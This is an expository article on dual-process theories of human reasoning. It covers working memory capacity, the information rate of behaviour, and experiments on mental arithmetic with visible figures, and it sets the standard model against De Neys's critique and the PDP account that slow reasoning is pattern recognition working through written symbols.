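# Fast recognition, slow reasoning and external aids: dual-process and tool-use accounts of human intellect

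## Fast recognition, slow reasoning and working memory

Adults recognise a friend's face in a fraction of a second and usually recall the name too. They cannot explain how they do it, and they cannot choose not to recognise the face. Multiplying 347 by 286 in their heads takes most adults minutes, and they lose track of a digit, have to go back, and want pencil and paper.

Psychologists who study reasoning describe this contrast with dual-process theories, which divide human thinking into two types of processing. In the study of reasoning, these theories date from the 1970s and 1980s. They reached a general readership through Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which calls the two types "System 1" and "System 2". Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about why deliberate thinking is so slow and why a pencil helps it so much.

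### Type 1 and Type 2 processing

Early writers on the subject gave each type of thinking a long list of attributes. One type was fast, unconscious, associative and biased, and the other was slow, conscious, rule-based and correct. Evans and Stanovich, who had helped to compile such lists, later kept only a few attributes as defining and treated the rest as features that often accompany them (*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, 2013).

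On their definition, Type 1 processing is autonomous. It runs whenever its trigger appears, without direction from deliberate attention, and uses little working memory, the small store that keeps information available while a person uses it. Type 2 processing draws heavily on working memory and makes hypothetical thinking possible. To think hypothetically, a person has to keep a supposition separate from what they actually believe, an ability Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling. For example, someone who wonders whether an earlier train would have got them to a meeting on time has to picture themselves on that train without believing they caught it.

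| | Type 1 processing | Type 2 processing |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Autonomous; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; allows decoupling and mental simulation |
| Common but not necessary | Fast, effortless, unconscious, many operations at once | Slow, effortful, conscious, one step at a time |

The lower row is only a rough guide. Applying explicit rules quickly and carelessly is still Type 2 processing, and both types have conscious and unconscious aspects. Practice can also move an operation from one column to the other. For example, a child works out 7 × 8 by adding sevens, whereas an adult remembers the answer. Evans and Stanovich gave up the "System" labels because they suggest two systems in the brain, while Type 1 processing includes a mix of inborn perceptual abilities, emotional responses, habits and overlearned associations. Some critics doubt that thinking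 divides into two kinds at all.

The definition of Type 2 processing combines working memory load with supposition, which Stanovich calls decoupling. Evans has emphasized working memory, while Stanovich has emphasized decoupling. They reconcile the two by pointing out that people with a large working memory also tend to score well on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which Stanovich ties to decoupling. A correlation between test scores is rather weak evidence that the two are one process. Mental multiplication, for example, fills working memory but requires very little supposition.

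A short puzzle shows how the two types work together. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1 and the two together cost 2*x* + 1. Setting this equal to 1.10 gives *x* = 0.05, so the ball costs 5 cents.

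The wrong answer probably comes from reading "costs $1 more than the ball" as "costs $1", which leaves 10 cents for the ball. Psychologists call this replacement of a hard question with a similar, easier one attribute substitution. In the account that Evans and Stanovich favour, Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, which Type 2 processing may or may not override. Solving the puzzle therefore requires both overriding the default and finding a better answer. People often don't override the default because it feels right. In experiments that Evans and Stanovich cite, people who were confident of their first answer spent less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

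The algebra in the bat-and-ball problem is trivial and hardly loads working memory, so people who answer 10 cents have mostly failed to check. Nobody has a tempting default answer to 347 × 286. People know they must work it out, and the difficulty is keeping track of the parts. A pencil obviously helps with keeping track, but it is less obvious that it helps people who fail to check an intuitive answer.

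Both types of processing can produce right or wrong answers. Type 1 does very well when the surroundings offer reliable cues and a person has had long practice with them, as with faces. Type 2 can go wrong too, for instance when people use it to justify an answer they have already chosen.

### How much working memory holds

For decades, the usual estimate for the capacity of short-term memory, the older name for much the same store, was seven items, after a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller. Miller offered the number cautiously and was more interested in how people increase their effective capacity by grouping items. Someone who sees only letters in *fbicbsibmirs* has twelve items to remember, but an American who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has four. Each of these is a chunk, a group of items that practice has turned into one familiar unit.

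Counting chunks instead of items lowers the estimate. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that people hold about four chunks on average. People who hear a list of digits silently repeat and group them, so the raw score reflects these strategies as well as the capacity of the store itself. Cowan therefore gathered results from procedures that make the strategies hard to use, such as briefly showing more items than anyone could rehearse or having people repeat a single word while the list was presented. Indirect evidence also pointed to a limit of about four. People slow down and make more mistakes when they count more than about four objects at a glance, and when they name all the members of a category they can think of, the names come in bursts of about four. Across these methods, group averages fell between three and five chunks, and individuals ranged from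 two to six.

Most of the researchers whose work Cowan reviewed had not measured chunks directly. Cowan inferred from each procedure that one item made one chunk, and took the agreement between the results as support for that inference. This reasoning could be partly circular, though later experiments have reduced that concern. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, review studies in which people learned pairs of words and then recalled lists while the experimenters blocked silent rehearsal. People recalled about three chunks whether a chunk was one word or a learned pair. With familiar triads such as "leather brief case", they again recalled about three or four chunks.

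Psychologists disagree about what limits working memory. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes the "slots" theory, in which a person stores roughly four items precisely and guesses at the rest. In the rival "resource" theory, a person can store any number of items, but each extra one makes the memory of all the others less exact. Other psychologists think that the main constraint is time, or that pictures and words have separate limits. But on all of these accounts, a person can keep only a little material accurate at once unless they can group it or keep rehearsing it.

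The size of a chunk seems to have no such limit. Cowan cites work by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon, who found that expert chess players hold no more chunks than weaker players do, only larger ones. An expert who sees a familiar arrangement of pieces as one chunk has working memory left to think about it. Recognizing such an arrangement, or FBI in a string of letters, is Type 1 processing, so deliberate reasoning depends on fast recognition even for the units it works with.

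Reasoning requires people to relate things to each other as well as hold them in mind. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005) tested how many variables people can consider jointly, using statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, people may prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference may be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This interaction has two variables. If the difference in preference strength between carrot and chocolate also depends on whether the cake has icing, the interaction has three, and a person cannot understand the pattern by taking the variables one at a time.

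The participants were thirty academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading this kind of data. Each problem gave them a bar graph and asked them to choose the wording that matched it. To control for the amount of material, the experimenters compared, for instance, two separate two-variable problems with a single three-variable problem, both using eight bars. Accuracy and speed dropped significantly between three variables and four. With five, the participants did no better than chance. They concluded that four variables are about the most a person can process at once. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, reported that confidence fell along with performance, and warned that workers who face too many variables may simplify the task and so make wrong decisions.

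The experiment tested only thirty people on one kind of problem, which is a small base for a general limit, although the choice of experienced participants does rule out the explanation that they could not read the graphs. It is also unclear whether this limit of four is the same as Cowan's. Cowan counts units in storage, while Halford's group counted the variables a person must relate at one moment, and Cowan lists Halford among the researchers who think storage and processing have separate limits. The experiment is also relevant to the use of a pencil, because the data were already on a graph and participants did not have to hold them in their heads, yet they still could not handle five variables.

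### How fast behaviour runs

Working memory limits how much a person can handle at a time. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that a person gets through about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They based this estimate on about a century of existing measurements of tasks such as typing, card memorising and video games, converting each into bits per second.

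Their example of a typist shows the method. A very good typist copying a manuscript manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English words average about five characters. A character might seem to carry a lot of information, since a keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each new letter tells a reader only about one bit on average. So:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

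The calculation leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key, which doesn't affect the task. Expert typists become much slower when they copy random letters, which shows that they rely on the predictability of English. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister restated the result by saying that the typist could produce something like a thousand different strings of letters in the next second.

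Zheng and Meister compare this with what the senses can take in. A single cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can signal about a hundred distinguishable levels and change its signal about twenty times a second, which gives about 270 bits per second. One eye has about six million cones, so together they could carry 1.6 billion bits per second. Rounded to a billion, that is a hundred million times what behaviour uses. The cones would reach this rate only under ideal stimulation, and the million nerve fibres that leave the eye carry at most about a tenth of it, which still leaves a ratio of up to about ten million.

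The figure of 10 is much softer than the headline suggests, as a selection from Zheng and Meister's own table shows.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (record holder) | 4.9 |
| Tetris, top players | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards (record holder) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects in drawings | 30–50 |

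The rates in the table span about a tenfold range. Reading is three to four times faster than typing, although both calculations assume one bit per character. A reader's eye rests on a spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters each time, which gives 28 to 45 letters a second. In the drawing experiment, people saw sixteen objects for half a second and most of them could name two. If they chose from about a thousand everyday nouns, two names are worth roughly 20 bits, or 40 bits per second. Zheng and Meister describe the rates of perception and action as evenly matched, but these entries fit that description poorly. Their main point still holds, because a factor of four is negligible next to a factor of a hundred million. The fourfold difference does matter when comparing fast recognition with slow reasoning, and recognition is at the fast end of the table.

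Almost none of the tasks in the table are purely Type 2. Typing, reading and Tetris are largely automatic after years of practice. The figure of 10 bits per second therefore describes human behaviour in general and cannot explain why mental multiplication takes so much longer than recognising a face. The paper's more useful point here is that people think about one thing at a time, although the eye processes a whole scene at once through a million parallel outputs. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although weighing them all together would be a great advantage. Zheng and Meister leave the cause open, but they do not think it is a shortage of neurons, since a simulated circuit of only 2,000 can reproduce simple decisions and the front of the human brain has about a billion.

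### External representations

A person who multiplies on paper still has the same few chunks of working memory and still takes one step at a time, but the written digits stay in place. A written digit is an external representation, which is a mark or object outside the head that stands for something and that a person can inspect or change. Notes, diagrams, the beads of an abacus and even fingers can also be external representations. Cowan mentions an experiment in which people learned to use their fingers to hold some of the digits in a memory test, and so recalled more than they otherwise could. He excludes such results from his estimate, along with any test in which the items stay visible during recall, because measuring the capacity of working memory alone requires removing these aids.

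Outside the laboratory, people seldom solve hard problems entirely in their heads. They write the problem down, which makes it difficult to tell how much of the reasoning is the person's own and how much depends on the page. Accounts differ on whether paper is a convenience for slow reasoning or part of what makes it possible. One view is that slow reasoning is a capacity of the brain that is limited by memory, and paper makes up for the limit. Another is that slow reasoning is fast recognition applied repeatedly to symbols, whether spoken, imagined or written, and could not happen without them. Others hold that long chains of reasoning developed late, through writing or the habit of arguing with one another.

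## The view that slow reasoning is a capacity of the brain which aids relieve

Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman treat slow reasoning as something the human brain can do by itself. Evans described it in *In two minds* (2003) as recent in evolution and distinctively human. On this view, a pencil takes over part of the remembering but adds nothing to the ability.

### The default-interventionist model

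Dual-process theorists disagree about how the two types of processing work together. The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman proposed that they run side by side and people resolve any conflict between the two answers afterwards. Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman hold that the default answer comes first and deliberation follows, if at all. Evans called theories of this kind "default-interventionist".

The main attraction of this arrangement is that it saves effort. An adult asked for half of $100 knows the answer at once and gains nothing by working it out. If deliberation ran all the time, it would tie up working memory on every such question. Anyone who waited for the slow answer before trusting the fast one would also lose the benefit of its speed. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) makes this case against the version in which fast and slow thinking run side by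 side, but it rejects much else in the standard model.

Overriding a default answer takes several steps. In the bat-and-ball problem, a person has to hold back "10 cents", suppose another price without yet believing it ("decoupling"), work out what the pair would then cost, and replace the old answer with the new one. Stanovich divides this work between two levels. The "algorithmic mind", whose strength shows in tests of fluid intelligence, does the holding back and the decoupling. The "reflective mind" consists of a person's goals and habits of thought, such as a tendency to look for other points of view or to think at length before answering, and it determines whether the override starts. On this account, a highly intelligent person can easily answer 10 cents, because their reflective mind may not start the override.

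The model also explains why deliberation is slow. Type 1 processing comes from many systems in the brain, which can run at once. Type 2 processing, according to Evans, draws on one central working memory, so two lines of deliberate thought compete for the same few chunks. Within a single line, the steps have to come in order because each uses the result of the one before. In 347 × 286, multiplying by 6 gives 2,082 and multiplying by 80 gives 27,760, which makes 29,842 so far. While working out 347 × 200, a person has to remember that total, the 347, the 2 and their place in the procedure. The numbers alone have nine digits, and working memory holds about four chunks.

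Holding the digits in mind also interferes with calculating. The working memory entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) explains that people use the same capacity to store and process information, and that they quickly forget what they stop attending to. Someone multiplying in their head therefore starts to forget the total while calculating, and has to stop calculating to rehearse it. If the total is written on paper, they can give full attention to the next step and look it up when it is time to add.

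If this view is right, filling people's working memory with something irrelevant should impair their deliberate reasoning but not their Type 1 answers. Keeping the information they need in view should undo at least part of the impairment.

### Judging arguments under a memory load

Much of the evidence for the first prediction comes from arguments whose conclusions people already believe or disbelieve. In three experiments published in 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed necessarily from their premises. Evans and Stanovich give the combined percentages of people who accepted each kind of argument.

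| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

One of the invalid arguments went roughly like this. Nothing addictive is inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive, which leaves open whether anything other than cigarettes is addictive. But the conclusion is obviously true, and 71% of people accepted this kind of argument. A believable conclusion raised acceptance by 33 percentage points for valid arguments and by 61 for invalid ones, an effect psychologists call belief bias. Logic mattered as well, since people accepted far more valid than invalid arguments when the conclusions were unbelievable.

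De Neys, in *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006), tested whether resisting this pull takes working memory. In the study, 308 first-year psychology students in Leuven each judged eight arguments. In four of them, belief conflicted with logic. For example, if all mammals can walk and whales are mammals, it follows that whales can walk, though nobody believes it. In the other four, belief and logic favoured the same answer. Before each argument, two groups saw a pattern of dots in a three-by-three grid for 850 milliseconds, which they had to reproduce after answering. One group saw four scattered dots and the other saw three dots in a row, which take very little effort to remember. A third group had no dots to remember.

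The dots made no difference when belief and logic agreed, but when the two conflicted, scores fell steadily as the load increased. Among students in the top third for working memory capacity, those who remembered four dots scored 13% lower than those who had no dots. The drop was 16% in the middle third and 22% in the bottom third. The experiment was too small to show that these drops differ, and the drop in the top third was statistically weak.

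Some theorists had suspected that people with little working memory reason only by Type 1 processing. If that were so, the dots would not have disrupted the reasoning of the bottom third. These students evidently deliberated too, but succeeded less often. The results also count against the simpler explanation that the dots distracted people from reading the premises, since that would have lowered scores on all eight arguments. The effect was modest, with the load accounting for about 5% of the variation in scores on the conflicting arguments after allowing for the other factors.

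Later results are more mixed. De Neys lists several studies that found little or nothing. In one of them, *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (2016), Robison and Unsworth gave similar arguments to 157 people in the first of two experiments.

### Adding with the figures in view

Mental arithmetic is a cleaner test of the second prediction because it has no tempting wrong answer. Someone adding 352 and 478 recalls that 2 and 8 make 10, carries 1, recalls that 5 and 7 make 12, adds the carried 1, and so on. Recalling each fact from long-term memory takes little effort. The hard part is keeping the interim and carried figures in mind until they are needed. Graham Hitch, one of the two psychologists who developed the best-known model of working memory, found in 1978 that people did better with an external record of the problem. *The multicomponent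 model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch et al., 2024) still cites that work as an example of what temporary storage is for.

Furst and Hitch (2000), in *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory in mental arithmetic*, separated storing numbers from calculating with them. Thirty students added pairs of three-digit numbers. Eighteen saw each pair for four seconds, about as long as it takes to read it aloud, and the other twelve could see it until they finished. In some trials they also repeated the word "the" once a second, which stops people from silently rehearsing numbers. In others they recited the alphabet from a random letter. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

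| | Figures shown for four seconds | Figures visible throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Adding only | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Adding while repeating "the" | 32.4 | 9.3 |
| Adding while reciting the alphabet | 31.7 | 10.2 |

Repeating "the" to block rehearsal doubled people's errors when they had to remember the figures, but had no effect when they could keep looking at them. The increase was largest on problems with the most carrying. Among people who saw the figures only briefly, repeating "the" raised errors from 26% to 54% on problems with two carries, while problems without carrying produced almost no errors. The most common mistake the experimenters could identify was forgetting a carry. Correct answers took five to seven seconds in every condition, so keeping the figures in view made people more accurate but no faster. The groups were small, and the overall test for an interaction between blocking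 rehearsal and keeping the figures in view narrowly missed significance, although the separate comparisons were clear.

Children show the same pattern. Adams and Hitch (1997), in *Working memory and children's mental addition*, tested English- and German-speaking children between seven and eleven and found that they could add larger numbers when the figures stayed visible. The children knew how to add, and memory was at least part of what held them back.

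A second experiment by Furst and Hitch shows that this help is limited. Twenty-four students added numbers that remained visible while they alternated between the alphabet and the days of the week, saying "D, Friday, E, Saturday". Alternating requires people to keep interrupting a familiar sequence, and it impaired the students' addition even though they did not have to remember the problem. The more carries a sum contained, the worse they did at the alternating task. Furst and Hitch suggest that carrying makes a similar demand, because a person has to interrupt the usual run of steps to do it. Keeping the numbers visible therefore reduces what a person has to remember, but the person still has to control the procedure.

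The experiments probably understate how much paper helps, since the instructions forbade notes and people working on paper usually write down the carry. But losing part of one's short-term memory does not always impair calculation. Furst and Hitch acknowledge that one patient could remember only three digits yet added numbers such as 173 and 68 normally after hearing them, so people may have more than one way to remember a number.

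### Whether there are two kinds of processing

These results all concern the limits of memory. Critics of dual-process theory can accept them, because their objection is to the claim that intuition and deliberation differ in kind.

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected that the attributes on the traditional lists, such as fast, unconscious and associative, do not reliably occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that six either-or attributes allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, of which a theory of two types permits only two. David Melnikoff and John Bargh later made a similar objection. Evans and Stanovich, who cut their own list down to working memory and decoupling, reply that no dual-process theorist had claimed that the attributes match perfectly, and that the theory needs only one attribute that cleanly separates the types.

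The reply works, but the definition no longer includes much of what made the theory popular, such as the idea that the fast type is ancient and prone to bias. Some critics doubt that even a reduced list will divide thinking neatly. *How Many Minds Do We Need?* (Mugg, 2015) proposes a single reasoning system that resembles a sound engineer's mixing board, in which reasoning can be automatic or controlled, and conscious or unconscious, and each setting can vary independently.

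Magda Osman and others argued that thinking varies along a continuum. Evans and Stanovich reply that differences in care and effort are differences of mode within Type 2 processing, not points on a continuum between the two types. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, so one theory should cover both. Evans and Stanovich reply that any process a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so following rules does not settle whether one mechanism or two produces the judgements.

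The dispute over belief bias is harder to settle. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see only a conflict between two rules, one about plausibility and one about logic. Evans and Stanovich agree that the conflict alone does not show more than that, and base their case on how people reason under cognitive load or a deadline. Under these conditions, people rely more on belief as their accuracy drops. If the load or deadline only made the task harder, they would guess more and their errors would be random.

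But a single-process theory can accommodate this too. In *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023) propose treating reasoning as a decision based on several cues and see little reason to keep the distinction between intuition and deliberation. On this account, believability could be a strong cue and validity a weak one that people use less when distracted. Evans and Stanovich can still cite brain imaging, and studies in which cognitive ability correlates with deliberate reasoning but not with intuitive responding.

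More recently, researchers have written the rival theories as mathematical models and compared how well they fit people's behaviour. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, had 128 people make 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, participants saw four experts' predictions of whether each stock would do well, and how often each expert had been right before. Half the participants were told to decide quickly and intuitively, and half to reflect and take their time.

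Forst and Glöckner did not find that the second group used more explicit rules, as it should have if deliberation is a separate, stepwise process. Such rules include following the best expert who distinguishes between the stocks, or weighting each prediction and adding them up. In both groups, a network model fitted most people best. In this model, the predictions and the options all strengthen or weaken one another at once until one option wins. Deliberate choices came closer to the statistically best answer and took much longer, but the same kind of process could account for both groups' choices.

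The display in this experiment kept every prediction on the screen, so participants had no interim results to remember. This made the task more like working with notes than doing mental multiplication. The experiment is good evidence that slow decisions need not be stepwise, but weak evidence about problems that people can solve only in steps.

Some doubt that the dispute has an answer. Dewey, in *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, reports De Neys's claim that no amount of data could show when a difference of degree becomes large enough to count as a difference in kind, and that the answer would not change any prediction. Dewey accepts this objection to the question as posed, but suggests asking instead whether people use one type of algorithm before they commit extra mental resources to a problem and a different type after. For either question, Dewey adds, the burden of proof falls on those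 who propose two types, since both sides already accept that there is at least one.

### Correct answers that come first

De Neys's own main objection applies whether there is one kind of process or two. It is to the assumption, which De Neys calls exclusivity, that some answers are available only through deliberation. The default-interventionist model relies on this assumption to explain errors in reasoning. For instance, suppose people can win a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although it gives them a 9% chance of winning and the small tray gives them 10%. The standard explanation is that people count the red marbles intuitively but can compare the ratios only by deliberating.

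Valerie Thompson and colleagues devised a way to check this in 2011. In their two-response method, people immediately give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one set of these experiments, in which participants had three seconds for their first answer. In one version they also had to remember a grid pattern while answering, which limited their working memory as well as their time. Bago and De Neys (2017) explain that, under the standard model, people who end up with the right answer to such problems must first have had the wrong one and then corrected it by deliberation.

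According to De Neys, people who end up with the correct answer have typically given it at the first attempt. This holds for the bat-and-ball problem and other classic problems, and experimenters have found similar patterns in moral dilemmas and in choices about sharing money. People rarely correct a wrong first answer after reflection. Those who answer wrongly still seem to notice a conflict between intuition and logic. They take longer and feel less confident than on matched problems where the two agree, even under cognitive load.

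Other experiments test how much time and working memory contribute. De Neys cites a large study in which Lawson, Larrick and Soll restricted deliberation on a wide range of such tasks, and accuracy fell from 62% to 52%. Deliberation helped, but participants still gave most of the correct answers when it was restricted, though some of these must have been guesses.

People may have deliberated briefly within the three seconds they were given. De Neys replies that a tighter deadline and a heavier load do not usually change the results, but concedes that no experiment can exclude the possibility, because dual-process theorists have never specified how much time or load would make deliberation impossible. Without such a threshold, experiments cannot refute exclusivity, and the older load experiments, including De Neys's own from 2006, could not establish it.

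The standard model also has a logical difficulty. If people deliberate only when the default is wrong, something has to tell them that it is wrong. But if only deliberation can produce the right answer, they would have to deliberate first in order to find out whether they need to. De Neys's solution is to let intuition supply both answers. Years of schooling with fractions, for example, would make a comparison of ratios partly automatic. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and a person's uncertainty *U* depends on how close the two strengths *I*₁ and *I*₂ are:

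*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

If two intuitions have strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, the uncertainty is 0.5 and the person may well go with the stronger one. With strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.9, which is more likely to pass the threshold at which deliberation starts. Deliberating changes the strengths, and the person stops when the uncertainty drops below the threshold. A problem such as 347 × 286 prompts no intuition, so both strengths are zero and the uncertainty is 1, the maximum.

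*Computational models of dual system reasoning* (Purcell, Beucler and colleagues, including De Neys, 2025) fits six models to data from two-response experiments. In each model, evidence builds up for both the right and the wrong answer until one reaches a threshold. Some of the models allow deliberation to work differently from intuition, for instance by letting the competing answers inhibit one another more strongly. The simplest model uses the same settings for the first and second answers, and it fitted about 70% of individuals best. A minority were better fitted by a model in which confidence in the first answer affects how much evidence a person needs for the second. The results are preliminary, but they agree with Forst and Glöckner's.

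The two-response findings change the explanation of errors on problems like the bat and ball. Many people who solve these problems seem to have practised the right principle well, rather than being better at holding back a wrong answer. The findings are much less relevant to long calculations. Almost nobody can work out 347 × 286 within three seconds, and De Neys agrees that people can only deliberate when intuition offers no answer.

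### What deliberation does, and which part paper relieves

If correct answers often come without deliberation, theorists need another account of what deliberation is for. In *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* (2025), De Neys argues that it has several complementary functions, including response control, response generation, response justification and regulation.

The 2023 article illustrates most of these. Control means suppressing one of the competing intuitions. Generation means producing an answer that intuition did not offer, usually by following a series of rules. To multiply 220 by 30, for example, people can multiply 22 by 3 and add back the two zeros to get 6,600, remembering each result for the next step. Justification means looking for arguments to support an answer, including a wrong one that already feels right. The closest counterpart to regulation is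 the 2023 model's feedback loop, in which deliberation raises or lowers the uncertainty that keeps deliberation going.

The experiments on arithmetic suggest that paper mainly helps with generation, where interim results build up and where Furst and Hitch's participants made fewer errors when they could see the figures. It is less clear that paper helps with control. A person who is sure that the ball costs 10 cents has no reason to pick up a pencil, and carrying still demanded attention when every figure was visible. Writing down the two prices and adding them makes the mistake easy to see, but only after the person has decided to check. Paper could help or hinder justification, since people can write down arguments for a bad answer as easily as for a good one.

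People's dependence on notes is therefore poor evidence for two kinds of thinking. To explain it, a theory needs a working memory that holds little and loses what a person stops attending to, and problems whose later steps use the results of earlier ones. Mugg's single-system theory and Evans and Stanovich's two-type theory could each include both. Two types alone would not explain the dependence, because a person with a separate deliberate type of processing and unlimited working memory could multiply long numbers without writing anything down.

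The standard view is well supported in tying long reasoning to working memory and in predicting that visible figures will help. It explains less well how the reasoning works. Evans and Stanovich specify what Type 2 processing needs and what it makes possible but, as the philosopher Keith Frankish objects, they do not identify the mechanism that carries it out.

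## The view that slow reasoning is fast recognition working through symbols

Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues had already given one answer to Frankish's objection in 1986. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, they argued that people have no special mechanism for reasoning. On their account, the brain recognises patterns, and people reason by rearranging a problem until they can solve it by recognition. Someone multiplying on paper sees what to write, writes it, looks at the result and sees what to write next.

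The "PDP" in the title stands for parallel distributed processing, the researchers' name for networks of many simple units that work at the same time. Two of the four researchers, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton, also helped revive neural network research in the 1980s.

### Settling on an interpretation

Their simplest example is the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as a cube facing either of two ways. The network has sixteen units, eight for each interpretation. Each unit represents a guess about one corner of the drawing, for example that the lower left corner belongs to the front face. An active unit raises the activity of its three neighbours in the same interpretation and lowers the activity of two rival units in the other. All the units are off at first, and they change one at a time in random order. Once a few neighbours happen to come on, they switch on more neighbours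 and shut down their rivals, until one interpretation is fully on and the other fully off, and the network has "settled".

One number measures how well a state of the network satisfies all these constraints:

*G* = Σ *wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ* + Σ *inputᵢaᵢ*

Here *a* is the activity of a unit, from 0 to 1, *w* is the strength of the connection between two units, and the input is the evidence from the drawing. The first sum runs over pairs of units. Suppose connections between neighbours have a strength of 1 and those between rivals −1.5, so that two rivals cancel three neighbours, as they do in the network. One complete interpretation contains twelve pairs of neighbours, one for each edge of the cube, so the first sum is 12. Turning on all sixteen units gives 24 pairs of neighbours and 16 pairs of rivals, so the sum is 24 − 24 = 0. The network moves towards states with a higher *G*, which is why it ends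 up with one sensible cube. Of its 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible on-off states, it almost always reached one of the same two when the input was weak. Strong input occasionally produced a third, an impossible cube with two front faces.

Settling is fast because all the units work together. Rumelhart and colleagues suppose that it takes a few tenths of a second and that the network then stays in the same state for about half a second. But a set of units can represent only one pattern at a time, so anything that takes several seconds has to be a series of settled states. This limit may explain why people think about only one thing at a time, a question Zheng and Meister left open.

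A network like this settles once and stays there unless its input changes, but its own output can change that input. To show how, the researchers built a network of 67 units that plays tic-tac-toe. Forty of the units detect patterns along the eight winning lines, such as two of the network's own pieces and an empty square. Given a board, the network settles on a move, the opponent replies, and the new board makes it settle again. The researchers then connected it to a near-identical network that predicted the opponent's replies, and the pair played a whole game without outside input. The simulated opponent made a mistake and lost.

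The researchers chose the detectors themselves, so the demonstration does not show how anyone would learn to play this way. It does show that a sensible sequence of steps needs no separate planner, at least in a game where the board contains everything the next move depends on.

### Multiplying 343 by 822

If the brain works by settling, it is puzzling that people can do logic and mathematics. Rumelhart and colleagues explain this by a combination of three abilities. People are good at matching patterns, at anticipating the results of their actions, and at changing their surroundings, particularly by making marks and objects that stand for something else. Many animals share the first two abilities, but the researchers think the third sets human thinking apart.

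An expert chess player can look at a board and see a good move. Hardly anyone can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer, but most adults can see the first step, which is to write a 6 under the 3 and the 2. Rumelhart and colleagues show only that step. The usual school method gives the rest:

```
       343
     × 822
   -------
       686
     6,860
   274,400
   -------
   281,946
```

The table shows what each line requires. Its last column assumes someone working without paper who adds the first two lines together at once and forgets each digit after its last use.

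| Line | What a person recognises | What is on the paper | What a person without paper has to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| 686 | 2 × 3 = 6, 2 × 4 = 8, 2 × 3 = 6 | The problem and 686 | 343, 82 and 686 (8 digits) |
| 6,860 | A 0 goes first, then the same three products | Also 6,860 | 343, 8, 686 and 6,860 (11 digits) |
| 274,400 | Two 0s go first; 8 × 3 = 24; 8 × 4 = 32, and 2 makes 34; 8 × 3 = 24, and 3 makes 27 | Also 274,400 and any carries | 7,546 and, at worst, five more digits (9 digits) |
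| 281,946 | 8 + 6 = 14; 6 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 19; 6 + 4 + 1 = 11; 7 + 1 = 8 | Everything | 7,546 and the 2,744 of 274,400 (8 digits) |

The calculation takes nine products and nine small additions, all of which adults learned in primary school. On paper, a person has to remember little more than a carried digit or a column's running total. Without paper, the load never falls far below eight digits, about twice the usual estimate of working memory capacity, which is four chunks. Grouping the digits helps a little, but 7,546 is not a familiar unit like FBI.

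People doing arithmetic without aids have to do more than remember digits. According to *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance*, people adding a long series of numbers this way have to rehearse interim totals, keep track of which numbers they have already added, and direct their attention to the next one. On paper, the layout does some of this work. The row of finished digits ends where the next digit should go, so a person can see both what the earlier steps produced and which step comes next. In this respect, multiplication on paper is like tic-tac-toe, because the page shows nearly everything the next step depends on.

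Paper also makes it possible to check the work, because a wrong step stays on the page where it can be found. Without checking, a person who gets each of the eighteen small steps right 99% of the time will get the final answer right only about 83% of the time (0.99¹⁸), assuming the mistakes are independent.

This account explains why Furst and Hitch's participants made fewer mistakes when the figures stayed in view, because they could recognise each step from what was in front of them. But the standard view predicts the same result. The two views differ on what a person is doing when nothing is visible.

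### Imagining the marks

Rumelhart and colleagues argue that people can do some arithmetic and logic with their eyes closed because they have learned to imagine written marks. They call this ability the tricky part of their story, since it seems to show that people don't need the marks. Someone who has often multiplied on paper can picture writing the problem down and picture the result of each step, and can finish a simple enough problem this way.

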